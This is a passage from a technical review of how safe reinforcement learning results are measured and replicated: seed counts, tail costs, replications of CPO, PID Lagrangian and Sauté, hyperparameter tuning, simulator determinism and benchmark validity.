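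Methods that share code and test layouts tend to have correlated errors, which lowers the 93%. It would fall to 28% if the eight averages always moved together exactly. Costs are also rarely normally distributed, and skewed costs can make the problem worse. Suppose 80% of seeds give a cost of 22.5 and 20% give a cost of 60. The mean and standard deviation are still 30 and 15, but the average of three seeds now looks safe whenever none of them gives the higher cost, which happens 51% of the time.

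Requiring the whole 95% interval to lie under the limit gives much better protection. If errors are normally distributed, a method whose true cost is at or above the limit has at most a 2.5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of eight such methods passes is at most 18%. With only three seeds, however, many safe methods would also fail the test.

Selection can also happen within a method. Henderson and colleagues noted in 2017 that it was "not uncommon" for papers on reward to report only the best few of several runs. If a team in the example trained five seeds and reported only the three with the lowest cost, it would typically report an average of about 22 when the true average was 30.

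### What "violations reduced by 74%" depends on

Many papers report a safety gain as a percentage reduction relative to a baseline, so the figure includes noise from both methods' results. If two of the equally unsafe methods above are compared using three seeds each, the one labelled new will appear to cut cost by at least 25% about 24% of the time, and by at least half about 6% of the time.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new way to adjust the penalty in Lagrangian methods, borrowed from control engineering, and compares it with an earlier controller called PID. The paper reports up to 74% fewer violations, 89% smaller violations and 67% lower average cost. All three numbers match a single comparison on a task where a simulated racing car drives to goals. The share of training episodes over the cost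 limit in that comparison was 79.25% with PID and 20.43% with the best of three settings of the new method. This comparison has no measure of spread between seeds.

The main results for the same task, from five seeds, show a smaller relative reduction of 35%, from 72.3 ± 25.0% to 47.1 ± 21.6%. If the ± figures are standard deviations between seeds, a baseline one standard error lower would cut the reduction to 23%, and one standard error higher would raise it to 44%. A t-test on this task alone then gives a p-value of about 0.13, so the five seeds don't establish a difference.

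The 20.43% may also belong to a different experiment. The paper's appendix lists the same number under a different task and learning algorithm, where the PID baseline was 38.40%. If the number belongs there, the reduction is 47%, and the 74% comes from comparing results on two different tasks.

The evidence that the method reduces violations is stronger than the evidence for how much it reduces them. With PPO as the learning algorithm, it had fewer violations than PID on all twelve combinations of robot and task. If the two methods were equally good and the tasks independent, the chance of this would be about 1 in 4,000. But the reductions ranged from 17% to 100%, and some of the large ones came from very low baseline rates. On one task with a four-legged robot, violations fell by 75%, from 0.36% of episodes to 0.09%.

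### What an average cost hides

More seeds give a better estimate of the average cost, but a policy that meets the limit on average can still have episodes with very high costs. The average only weakly limits how common such episodes are. Because costs cannot be negative, at most $1/k$ of episodes can have a cost at least $k$ times the average, so a policy with an average cost of 25 could still have a cost of 250 in one episode out of ten.

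*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) measured this gap. Its method includes the episode's remaining safety budget in the policy's input, and replaces the reward with a penalty once the budget is used up. The paper compares this method with ones that constrain only the average cost, on a modified Safety Gym task where a car must reach a goal near a fixed danger zone. The costs below come from episodes recorded during training, not from a separate test of finished policies. The 90% quantile is the cost that one episode in ten reaches or exceeds.

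| Method | Mean cost | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no constraint | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| Lagrangian TRPO | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| PID Lagrangian | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Sauté | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Sootla and colleagues set the cost limit at the average cost of unconstrained TRPO, which is near 20 for the car, rather than at the usual 25. Lagrangian TRPO met that limit on average, but one episode in ten had a cost of 51 or more, about two and a half times the limit. Ranking methods by mean cost would also be misleading, because the PID version had the lowest mean of the three methods without a per-episode budget, yet its worst 1% of episodes were worse than the worst 1% for TRPO with no safety training.

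The chosen limit makes average constraints easy to criticise here. Unconstrained TRPO's average cost was already at the limit, so meeting the constraint required little change in behaviour from the Lagrangian methods. A tighter limit would have forced them to reduce cost further, and the tail would probably have shrunk as well. Even so, the table shows that a policy can satisfy an average constraint with almost no change in its worst episodes.

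Sauté reports a mean cost of 0.22 and a 99% quantile of zero. At most one episode in a hundred therefore had any cost, and those episodes must have averaged at least 22, which is slightly over the limit.

Small tests are especially poor at measuring rare, severe outcomes. Suppose 98% of a policy's episodes have a safety penalty of 10 and 2% have a penalty of 1,000, for a true mean of about 30. A test of 50 episodes will include none of the high-penalty episodes 36% of the time. The measured mean will then be exactly 10 with no variation, and the policy will look both safe and consistent.

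### When a small sample is enough

Few trials are needed to detect a large effect. By the formula above, distinguishing a 50% failure rate from a 5% one takes only about 15 trials per method. In Shithil and Liu's USB experiment, the two safety filters differed so much that a t-test on three sessions with each gives a p-value of about 0.003. The test assumes the counts are roughly normally distributed, which nobody can check with three sessions.

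Researchers sometimes check whether more seeds change their conclusions. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a method that learns from a fixed dataset, without trial and error. Its results on simulated robots stayed largely the same when the number of seeds rose from three to six. But the six included the original three, so some agreement was inevitable. Comparing the first three seeds with three new ones would have been a stricter test.

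Pairing can also reduce the number of trials needed. If two policies face the same starting positions and obstacles, differences in difficulty affect both equally, and only the trials where one fails and the other succeeds help tell them apart. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* calculates that 57 matched pairs can distinguish success rates that differ by 20 points. Without pairing, telling 50% from 70% takes about 93 trials per policy. The saving depends on how often the policies disagree. For failure rates of 10% and 5%, pairing cuts the requirement from 435 trials per policy to about 155 pairs in the best case, where the safer policy fails only when the other also fails. Pairing test layouts is different from pairing training seeds, which did not reduce the noise in Tetteh and Fleming's driving results.

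A formal guarantee can replace some of the sampling. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested its method on ten seeds with 1,000 episodes each, and reports the largest violation in any episode and the lowest safety rate of any seed as well as the averages. Without a proof, ten safe policies would still be consistent with up to 26% of future training runs being unsafe. If a proof covers every policy the training can produce, it removes that uncertainty, and the experiment only has to check that the proof's assumptions hold in the system under test.

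*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy the method runs during learning keeps its *expected* cost within the limit, but a single episode can still exceed it. Such theorems also depend on assumptions about how the robot moves, and testing ten seeds in a simulator that satisfies those assumptions cannot show whether a real robot satisfies them.

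## Reimplementing published safe reinforcement learning algorithms

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presented CPO, a training method with a mathematical bound on how far each new policy could exceed its cost limit. Researchers later tested CPO against simpler methods, then tested two other methods, PID Lagrangian and Sauté. Each team changed the tasks, the code or the underlying learning algorithm, so these tests are replications rather than reruns of the original experiments.

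### What CPO promised

A Lagrangian method raises its penalty only after measuring a violation of the safety limit, so its policies can break the limit for much of training. Achiam and colleagues wanted every intermediate policy to stay within the limit, or close to it, because a robot arm learning in a factory can hurt someone long before training ends.

CPO builds on TRPO, which improves a policy in small steps. At step $k$ it looks for the policy that solves

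$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] \le d, \qquad \bar{D}_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta.$$

The advantage $A^{\pi_k}(s,a)$ is the extra reward the robot can expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ instead of following its current policy $\pi_k$, and $A_C^{\pi_k}$ is the same quantity for cost. The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later costs count less. The first constraint adds the predicted change in cost to the current cost and keeps the sum under the limit $d$. CPO makes this prediction from states that the current policy visited, so it doesn't need to run the new policy first. The prediction is only accurate while the two policies behave similarly, so the second constraint caps the average difference between their action choices at $\delta$.

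Achiam and colleagues proved that a policy produced by this update satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest change in expected cost that the new policy's actions cause in any single state. The bound is very loose in practice. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the values in Sootla and colleagues' later experiments with CPO, the second term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$. If an unsafe step costs 1, the discounted cost of an episode can never exceed 100. Once $\epsilon_C$ passes 0.07, less than a tenth of one unsafe step, the bound permits any cost at all.

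The working algorithm also only approximates the update, because it replaces reward and cost with linear approximations estimated from samples. If no nearby policy seems to meet the cost limit, the algorithm takes a step that only reduces cost. For extra margin, Achiam and colleagues added *cost shaping*, in which a learned model predicts how likely the robot is to enter an unsafe state soon, and CPO adds that probability to the cost.

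"Constrained Policy Optimization" tested CPO on simulated robots that had to run in circles without leaving a safe area or collect apples while avoiding bombs, with five or ten seeds per task. CPO kept cost close to the limit on all the tasks. The comparison method, in effect a Lagrangian version of TRPO, usually met the limit by the end of training but often overshot or overcorrected earlier. For all but one task, these results show the shaped cost, not the true cost. In a separate comparison on true cost, CPO nearly met the limit without shaping, and shaping removed almost all of the remaining violations.

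### CPO on the Safety Gym tasks

Two years later, Ray and colleagues ran CPO on the 18 Safety Gym environments that have constraints. They measured final reward, final cost above the limit, and average cost per time step over all of training. The table gives each as a fraction of the result for PPO trained on reward alone.

| Method | Final reward | Final excess cost | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
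| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

CPO earned more than twice the reward of either Lagrangian method, but it removed only about 40% of PPO's excess cost, while they removed at least 97%. Ray and colleagues ranked any method that breaks the limit below any method that meets it, so CPO ranked below both Lagrangian methods. CPO's cost rate was also more than twice that of the Lagrangian methods during training, when its guarantee was meant to apply.

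Ray and colleagues wrote that this contradicted the 2017 result. They attributed it to approximation errors in CPO and inferred that the new environments were harder than earlier ones. The robots faced a new random layout in every episode. Results were worst with Doggo, a four-legged robot that was the hardest to control. CPO's excess cost was about 0.35 times PPO's with the two simpler robots and 1.07 times PPO's with Doggo.

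Ray and colleagues also left out cost shaping and used larger neural networks. They ran only three seeds per environment, but a gap this large over 54 training runs is unlikely to be luck. The base algorithm doesn't explain it either, since TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO both build on TRPO. The missing cost shaping is a more serious possibility. It made little difference on the 2017 tasks, but it could matter more where the approximations are worse.

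Joshua Achiam was first author on the CPO paper and a lead author on the Safety Gym study. His involvement makes the negative result more credible, because an inventor of CPO is less likely than most researchers to misunderstand it or want it to fail. It also means the study was not a fully independent check.

CPO did better in a later test by Sootla and colleagues, who ran it with the code that Ray and colleagues had released. On a simulated reaching arm with a cost limit of 10, CPO's cost averaged 9.95 during training, compared with 18.2 for unconstrained TRPO. CPO also met the limit of 20 on two simplified Safety Gym tasks where the danger zone never moved, but this was a weak test because unconstrained TRPO met it too, averaging 16.2 and 19.9. The same CPO code exceeded the limit on Ray and colleagues' tasks and met it on easier ones, which fits their explanation that difficulty was the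 cause.

### PID control of the safety penalty

By 2020 the Lagrangian approach was the method to beat. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, tried to fix its main weakness, which is that cost swings above and below the limit during training. The usual update adds up past violations, so the penalty $\lambda$ keeps growing until cost has already fallen below the limit, and then comes down late as well. Engineers know this behaviour from badly tuned controllers, and the standard remedy is to respond to the present error and its trend too. Stooke and colleagues set

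$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\big),$$

where $\Delta$ is the current cost minus the limit, $I$ is the running total of $\Delta$ (never below zero), and $\partial$ is the latest rise in cost, or zero if cost fell. With $K_P = K_D = 0$ this is the plain Lagrangian method.

On a difficult Doggo task, Stooke and colleagues found that adding the proportional term $K_P$ allowed high reward with fewer violations during training than the plain Lagrangian method achieved at any setting they tried. They called this a new state of the art over Ray and colleagues' benchmarks. That comparison is loose, because they gave their policy a memory (an LSTM network) and set the limit on this task at 50 instead of 25. The comparison with their own plain Lagrangian baseline is better evidence, because the baseline had the same network and limit. Each point in it averages four runs.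 The advantage also depended on $K_I$, since above about 0.1 the plain method kept violations low too, although its reward fell.

Sootla and colleagues compared the PID method with a plain Lagrangian method in 2022, on the reaching arm and the two simplified Safety Gym tasks. They built both on TRPO instead of PPO, without a memory, and used limits of 10 and 20. They saw no significant difference in performance "even after significant tuning efforts", though with PID the average cost was somewhat lower on all three tasks (5.7 against 6.4 on the arm, for example) and they noticed steadier training. The limit on the Safety Gym tasks was also so loose, as described earlier, that a better way of adjusting the penalty could make little measurable difference.

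Tomilin and colleagues returned to PPO in 2026 for their CRAX benchmark, again without a memory. On the easiest level, the PID version violated the limit less during training than the plain version on every task where either violated it. This replicates what Stooke and colleagues set out to show. The two versions were close by the end of training, however, and across all levels the PID version met the limit less often. Other teams have therefore confirmed that the PID version makes training smoother, but not that it produces a better final policy.

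### Sauté in another team's code

Sootla and colleagues' method, Sauté, penalises the policy once it has used up an episode's safety budget. In their tests, it kept nearly every episode within that budget. Tomilin and colleagues tested a PPO version of Sauté on eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. Its average safety cost was under 25 in 6 of the 24 settings, while PPO-Lagrangian's was under 25 in 23 of them.

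Even the 25% figure overstates the result, because plain PPO, which has no safety mechanism, also met the limit in three of the six safe settings. The other three were the three levels of one task, reaching with a two-jointed arm. In the remaining settings, Sauté's average cost ranged from 35 to 480.

But there is good reason to doubt that this was a fair test of Sauté. The method tracks the remaining budget $z$, as a fraction of the limit, by

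$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t/d}{\gamma_l}, \qquad z_0 = 1.$$

Sootla and colleagues set the safety discount $\gamma_l$ to 1 in all their experiments, so the budget could only shrink. Tomilin and colleagues used 0.99 for what appears to be the same setting. The formula divides the remaining budget by this discount at every step, so a value of 0.99 enlarges it by about 1% each time. If the CRAX code applies the formula without rescaling the budget, a policy can incur a cost of $(1-0.99) \times 25 = 0.25$ per step indefinitely without using up its budget. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, the total cost would be 250, ten times the limit of 25. The reaching task has episodes of only 200 steps, which may be why Sauté worked there.

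Tomilin and colleagues' sweep of settings fits this account. With a discount of 0.95, which by the same calculation permits more than one unit of cost per step, Sauté's cost was 84 to 102 on the three tasks they tried. With 0.999, its cost was between 0.2 and 11.4, but its reward was slightly negative on the two navigation tasks. Moving the discount toward its original value therefore made the policies safe but useless on those two tasks. They didn't report a run with a discount of exactly 1, or one that changed both the discount and the penalty.

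The sweep also suggests that these figures may not be stable. On the easiest block-pushing task, Sauté's cost is 244 in the main results, which use ten seeds, but 48 in the sweep, which uses three seeds and nominally the same settings. Either Sauté's cost varies greatly between seeds or something else differed between the two experiments.

The tasks had also changed. Sootla and colleagues kept the danger zone in one place in Safety Gym because a method that tries to make every episode safe cannot succeed if a random layout leaves no safe route. CRAX places its hazards at random. The low score is good evidence that a team cannot expect Sauté to be safe on a new benchmark with these settings, but only weak evidence against the original paper's results.

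### A ranking that depends on the cut-off

In each setting, Tomilin and colleagues award a "win" to the method with the highest reward among those with an average cost below 25. Many methods push cost right up to the limit because staying further below it usually means earning less reward. Small differences in cost then decide whether a method qualifies. The third column below shows the share of safe settings, recalculated from the published costs with a cut-off of 27.

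| Method | Safe at 25 | Safe at 27 | Wins (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 96% | 100% | 2 |
| FOCOPS | 83% | 96% | 6 |
| PPO with PID Lagrangian | 79% | 100% | 1 |
| P3O | 71% | 88% | 8 |
| CRPO | 58% | 88% | 3 |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| PPO with Sauté | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| PPO, no constraint | 12% | 12% | 2 |

The PID version failed in five settings, all with costs between 25.2 and 26.5. With ten seeds and intervals that often span several units of cost, these narrow misses are weak evidence that PID is less safe than the plain method. Sauté's failures, by contrast, don't depend on the cut-off.

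The ranking also depends on the measure. PPO-Lagrangian was safe in the most settings but had only two wins, because it often earned little reward. P3O, which gradually raises a penalty while the policy exceeds the limit, had the most wins but exceeded the limit in seven settings. Unconstrained PPO won twice, on tasks where the limit was too loose to matter.

### One default setting, unequal effects

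Tomilin and colleagues gave the PPO-based methods the same general settings, taken from a library whose developers had tuned them for robots without safety constraints. Shared settings can favor some methods over others. For example, FOCOPS doesn't use PPO's clip parameter, so a poor value for it harms only the other methods.

The effect of the clip parameter on block-pushing, described earlier, comes from a sweep with three seeds per configuration on the easiest level of three tasks. The first row has the default settings. Of the next two rows, one changes only the clip parameter and the other changes only the entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for varying its actions.

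| Reward | Reaching a goal | Pushing a block | Reaching with an arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian, default | 33.9 | 25.3 | 38.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, clip 0.1 instead of 0.3 | 37.2 | 81.2 | 108.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, larger entropy bonus | 36.4 | 70.1 | 117.3 |
| FOCOPS, default | 36.8 | 50.3 | 112.9 |

At the default settings, FOCOPS is far ahead on two of the tasks. After one change to PPO-Lagrangian, FOCOPS is behind on block-pushing and about level on the others. Averages over three seeds are noisy on these tasks, but noise of the usual size would not explain a change from 25 to 81. PPO-Lagrangian's cost was between 23.8 and 25.6 in all nine cells.

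FOCOPS also improved with different values of its own settings and somewhat longer training, reaching 71 on block-pushing and 131 on the arm task. With the best configuration of each method, PPO-Lagrangian would therefore lead on one task and FOCOPS on the other. The published ranking uses the default clip of 0.3 throughout, so the number of wins partly reflects how well each method performs with that default.

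Of the three affected methods, only PPO-Lagrangian could have replaced FOCOPS as the winner on block-pushing with the lower clip value. The PID version and P3O also earned more than 81, but their costs were 25.1 and 25.9, so both would count as unsafe under the strict rule.

### One name for several algorithms

Even teams that test "the Lagrangian method" do not test the same program. The four later studies used it as follows.

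| Study | Base algorithm | Hidden layers of the policy | Cost limit | Runs per setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues | PPO and TRPO | 2 layers of 256 | 25 | 3 |
| Stooke and colleagues | PPO | 2 layers and an LSTM | 25 to 200 | 4 |
| Sootla and colleagues | mostly TRPO | 2 layers of 64 | 10 to 40 | 5 |
| Tomilin and colleagues | PPO | 4 layers of 32 | 25 | 10 |

Smaller differences in the code rarely appear in a paper's main text. Stooke and colleagues divide the combined objective by $1 + \lambda$ so that a large penalty doesn't cause an oversized update, and they do the same in their plain baseline. Sootla and colleagues start the penalty weight at 1, while Tomilin and colleagues start it at 0. In the CPO paper, Achiam and colleagues tried starting it at 1,000 on the simplest robot for the Lagrangian method they compared with CPO. That method then met the limit but could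 lose a lot of reward. A reader who knows only that a paper used a "Lagrangian baseline" can't tell which version it used.

Implementation details affect reward even without a safety constraint. In 2017, Henderson and colleagues compared public implementations of the same algorithms, including TRPO, and got markedly different rewards from different codebases.

Tomilin and colleagues made a similar comparison for a safe method, PPO-Lagrangian. They ran their own implementation in CRAX, and ran the one from OmniSafe, a shared library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, in the older Safety-Gymnasium simulator. Each implementation trained a four-legged robot to run under a speed limit, with ten seeds. Both ended with a reward near 3,000 and a cost that hovered around 25. During training, the CRAX version exceeded the limit less and levelled off after about 1.0 million steps, compared with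 1.9 million for OmniSafe.

One coding choice explains part of the early difference. The CRAX policy maps every action into the allowed range before sending it to the simulator. OmniSafe's policy can output an action outside that range, which the simulator then clips, but the penalty for effort is calculated from the unclipped action. This is partly why initial reward was about −10 in CRAX and −175 in OmniSafe. The physics engines also differed, so the experiment cannot attribute the remaining gap to the algorithm's code. It does show that two separately written versions can agree on the final result, at least on one simple task.

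Shared libraries remove many accidental differences between studies. Ray and colleagues released their implementations as Safety Starter Agents, and Sootla and colleagues built on them, so the CPO results from Sootla and colleagues are easier to compare with Ray and colleagues' 2019 results. But a mistake in the library would affect both studies in the same way. Sootla and colleagues partly guarded against this by trying some environments with a second library, and found no drastic differences.

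Across these codebases, the plain Lagrangian method has kept average cost near or below the limit more consistently than the methods proposed as improvements. But in Tetteh and Fleming's navigation tests, described earlier, standard algorithms mostly exceeded the limit even on average.

### Who tuned what

Researchers usually know their own method best and have the most reason to adjust it until it works. Sootla and colleagues are unusually open about how they tuned each method. On the double pendulum, they searched over four settings for the Lagrangian baseline and left Sauté at its defaults, and they did the same on the reaching arm. On the Safety Gym tasks, they searched over settings for Sauté without changing the settings of the plain Lagrangian and CPO baselines. This tuning favours Sauté in the Safety Gym comparison but not in the other two.

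A baseline can also be at a disadvantage because it was designed for a different goal. Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026), in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, compare a new safe method with five others on ten tasks, using six seeds. The cost limit is 25 for every method except RESPO, which is designed for a limit of zero. That stricter limit may explain any shortfall in RESPO's reward, and readers can tell because Simsir and colleagues label it a hard-safety baseline. The baselines include PPO-Lagrangian and a Lagrangian version of SAC, but not CPO, PID Lagrangian or Sauté. Researchers can thus claim progress over the plain Lagrangian method without testing whether earlier improvements had already achieved it.

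When a method fails in another team's tests, its inventors can reasonably object that the team may have tuned it badly. Ray and colleagues cautioned that their hand-tuned settings did not indicate the best possible performance of any algorithm. The objection is strong for Sauté in CRAX, where one setting apparently differed from the original and had a large effect on cost. It is weaker for PID Lagrangian, which Sootla and colleagues tried hard to tune, and weaker still for CPO, which one of its inventors retested.

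The objection is limited, though, because anyone who adopts a method has to tune it without its inventors, and on a physical robot every badly tuned training run can cause the damage the method was supposed to prevent. If a method is safe only within a narrow range of settings, that should count in judging its safety. In CRAX, Sauté's cost on the goal-reaching task fell from 94 to 0.2 when the discount factor rose from 0.99 to 0.999, while PPO-Lagrangian's cost on the same task stayed between 23.3 and 25.0 across every setting in the sweep.

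### Telling a weak method from a weak replication

The easiest check is to run the new code on the original task before trying new ones. If it cannot match the original result, the code or settings are probably at fault, and a failure on new tasks is weak evidence against the method. Tomilin and colleagues did this check for PPO-Lagrangian in their comparison with OmniSafe. An equivalent for Sauté would be to reproduce Sootla and colleagues' pendulum results, which also used PPO, before moving to harder tasks.

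A team can also run the original code on the new tasks. If both versions fail there and both succeed on the old tasks, the method doesn't transfer. If only the new version fails, the problem is in the reimplementation. For CPO, the missing experiment is a run on Safety Gym with cost shaping switched back on. If CPO then stayed within the limit, the 2019 result would apply only to the version without shaping. If it still exceeded the limit, Ray and colleagues' explanation would have much stronger support.

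The team should tune each method with the same number of trial configurations, including the original authors' settings. It should then retrain the chosen configuration with new seeds, because the best of many noisy results looks better than it is. Reporting the results of every configuration is more informative than reporting only the best. If a method breaks the safety limit or fails the task in all of fifty reasonable configurations, bad tuning is unlikely to be the cause. If it succeeds in two of the fifty, the original authors and the critics may both have reported accurate results.

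## Simulators and benchmarks as a source of disagreement

The same policy can get a different safety score when someone reruns the test, moves it to another computer or rebuilds it in another simulator. Even a perfectly repeatable score can be weak evidence of the ability that readers infer from it.

### Running the same test twice

Many driving simulators run on game engines, whose developers care more about speed and smooth graphics than exact repetition. Safety engineers need exact repetition because, when a simulated car hits a pedestrian, they have to replay the collision to find its cause.

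In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) measured how much CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, varies when it runs the same scene repeatedly. They scripted six short scenes at a T-junction, ran each one 1,000 times and logged the position of every car and pedestrian. The routes were fixed in advance, so no learned policy could add variation. They accepted a variation of up to 1 cm, since an error of a metre would make it impossible to tell a collision from a near miss. The table shows the standard deviation of position between runs for the car or pedestrian that varied most, at the moment it varied most.

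| Scene | All results | Before any collision, computer load up to 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 1.0 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Car hits pedestrian | 59 cm | practically 0 |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | practically 0 | practically 0 |

Collisions and a heavily loaded computer accounted for the large deviations. The simulator already used a fixed time step, and in preliminary tests the engine's settings for better determinism made no significant difference. Chance and colleagues suggest ending each test at the first collision. That works if the benchmark measures only whether a collision happened, but not if it keeps scoring safety afterward.

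Large deviations can also be rare. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and the other three strayed by more than about 10 cm. A team that repeated the test only 100 times would have a 74% chance of seeing no large deviation.

Software testers call a test *flaky* if it can pass on one run and fail on the next with nothing changed. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Osikowicz and colleagues found a third of their CARLA driving scenarios potentially flaky, with causes including simulator bugs and the rendering engine. The rate was much lower in *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), at 1% to 5% depending on the definition of a failed test. That study left the flaky tests out of its dataset, and *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems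 Testing* (2025) notes that few other remedies exist. Discarding flaky tests is risky in safety work because a result is most likely to change between runs when a car only just hits or misses something, so the discarded tests probably include many near misses.

Better engineering can remove much of this variation. Policies usually communicate with Gazebo, a standard robot simulator, through separate messaging software, so an action may arrive several simulation steps late. In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) put the policy and the simulator in a single process, so that each action takes effect at the next physics step. They then ran ten training runs on a simulated drone hovering task, five with the same seed and five with different seeds. The five same-seed runs produced identical policies at every checkpoint, unlike the same-seed reruns in Tetteh and Fleming's driving experiments.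 Across the different seeds, the final reward averaged 18.1, with a standard deviation of 1.3.

All ten runs used the same hardware, and the policies received positions and velocities instead of camera images. The guarantee of exact repetition doesn't cover camera images.

Simulated results often can't be repeated exactly on different hardware. For *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran trained robot-arm policies on different processors and kept everything else fixed. Control runs on the same machine matched exactly. On LIBERO, a popular set of simulated household tasks, changing the main processor altered the simulation on all ten tasks, and on five of them it also changed the camera images and the robot's actions. In one task, a tiny difference in the first step became visible in the images at step 54, changed the robot's actions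 at step 58 and altered the recorded outcome at step 88. On another benchmark, CALVIN, 50 test sequences matched exactly on two different main processors, but a different graphics card changed the policy's first action.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that a second lab should follow the same protocol, record the outcome of each episode and check that the overall rates agree within sampling error, but should not have to match the original results bit for bit. This is sensible for a success rate, but it is not enough for rare accidents. If the original team saw one serious collision in 1,000 episodes, a second lab may be unable to recreate it, so the original team would need to keep a full log of that episode.

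### Rebuilding the test in another simulator

In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) tested the same pedestrian-warning software in two commercial car simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They simplified the scene to a straight street with one pedestrian crossing from the right. A search algorithm varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting position, direction and speed to find dangerous situations. They called a situation critical if the car hit the pedestrian, passed within a metre or came within half a second of impact. They counted a critical situation as a safety violation if the system also failed to detect the pedestrian.

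The search found critical situations in both simulators. But when the researchers ran the same situations in both, the safety violations and the movements of the cars and pedestrians differed notably. The only diagnosis that held in both simulators was that the system was likely to fail when the car drove faster than 72 km/h. An engineer with only one simulator could not have distinguished this finding from the ones that didn't carry over.

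The connection between the programs could also have caused disagreement, because the warning system missed about a fifth of Pro-SiVIC's messages. Borg and colleagues therefore ran each scenario in Pro-SiVIC 20 times and used the most common result. They judged that this removed the problem. Moving the test to Pro-SiVIC took considerable work during a two-month research visit, which may help explain why few teams attempt this kind of replication.

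Borg and colleagues recommend testing in several simulators, and *Two is Better Than One* (2023) offers some support for this. The researchers tested lane-keeping software in two general-purpose simulators and prioritized failures that occurred in both. Together, the simulators predicted failures on a digital twin (a virtual model of a particular vehicle) better than either did alone. The digital twin is itself a simulation, so this is only indirect evidence about real roads. A failure that appears in only one simulator may still be genuine, since the other may model the relevant physics or sensor badly.

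Results can disagree even when the physics engine is the same. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) compares two standard versions of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, both built on the MuJoCo engine. The DeepMind Control Suite version has an extra joint and a different reward, and its episodes continue after the robot falls, whereas a fall ends the episode in the OpenAI Gym version.

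With 30 seeds per algorithm, the ranking changed between the Gym and DeepMind versions. On the Gym version, two algorithms that learn a model of the environment matched or beat SAC, which does not learn one. On the DeepMind version, SAC performed poorly, but the other two earned no reward. When Voelcker and colleagues removed early endings from the Gym version, one model-based algorithm got worse, but the other and SAC scored about the same, so the ending rule does not explain most of the difference between versions. A newer model-based algorithm, TD-MPC2, does well on the DeepMind version, so not all model-based algorithms fail there.

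Voelcker and colleagues accept that the robots' sensors and controls differ, which could make these different tasks, but argue that an algorithm's ranking shouldn't depend on such details because researchers use Hopper as a stand-in for legged movement in general. Their experiment measured reward, but the rule for ending episodes could affect safety cost even more. If each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost and the episode stops at the first contact, no policy can have a cost above 1.

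Safety benchmarks can give similar results when their tasks match closely. In the CRAX comparison described earlier, PPO-Lagrangian reached similar final reward and cost in CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium. Tomilin and colleagues chose a running task because it needs only a standard robot model and a speed limit, which was 2.62 m/s in both. They also had to give both versions the same episode length and turn off a reward adjustment in CRAX. They deliberately made CRAX's navigation tasks harder, with denser hazards inside a walled arena, and say those scores are not comparable with published Safety-Gymnasium results.

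A shared cost limit doesn't make scores comparable either. Safety Gym assigns a cost of 1 to every unsafe step, while in many of CRAX's hazard zones the cost grows with depth, so a robot that grazes the edge incurs very little. CRAX also applies the limit of 25 to episodes of between 200 and 2,000 steps. A policy can therefore meet the limit with an average cost of 0.125 per step on the shortest task, but only 0.0125 on the longest.

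### What a manipulation score is evidence of

Other teams can often reproduce published scores for robot arms by rerunning the released policy. Jin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Nautilus*, ran policies from their official checkpoints on five benchmarks, using automatically generated code to connect policy and simulator. Most scores were close to the published ones.

Jiang and colleagues' audit examined whether scores on five manipulation benchmarks mean what researchers take them to mean. In March 2026 alone, 79 papers reported results on one of these benchmarks, LIBERO. The audit describes four ways a score can mislead and provides a test for each.

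*Shortcut solvability* means that a policy can score well without the ability the benchmark is supposed to require. LIBERO gives the robot written instructions, but Jiang and colleagues found that a model can score well on three of its four task sets without understanding language. They built a small model, or probe, with about 90 million parameters and no language encoder, and gave it a task number in place of the instruction. On those three sets, it came within one percentage point of the best published result. OpenVLA, a well-known model with 7 billion parameters, had scored between 54% and 88% on the four sets.

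| Benchmark | Probe's success rate | Best reported | Share of claimed records provably significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 92.4% to 100% | 98.8% to 100% | 19.8% |
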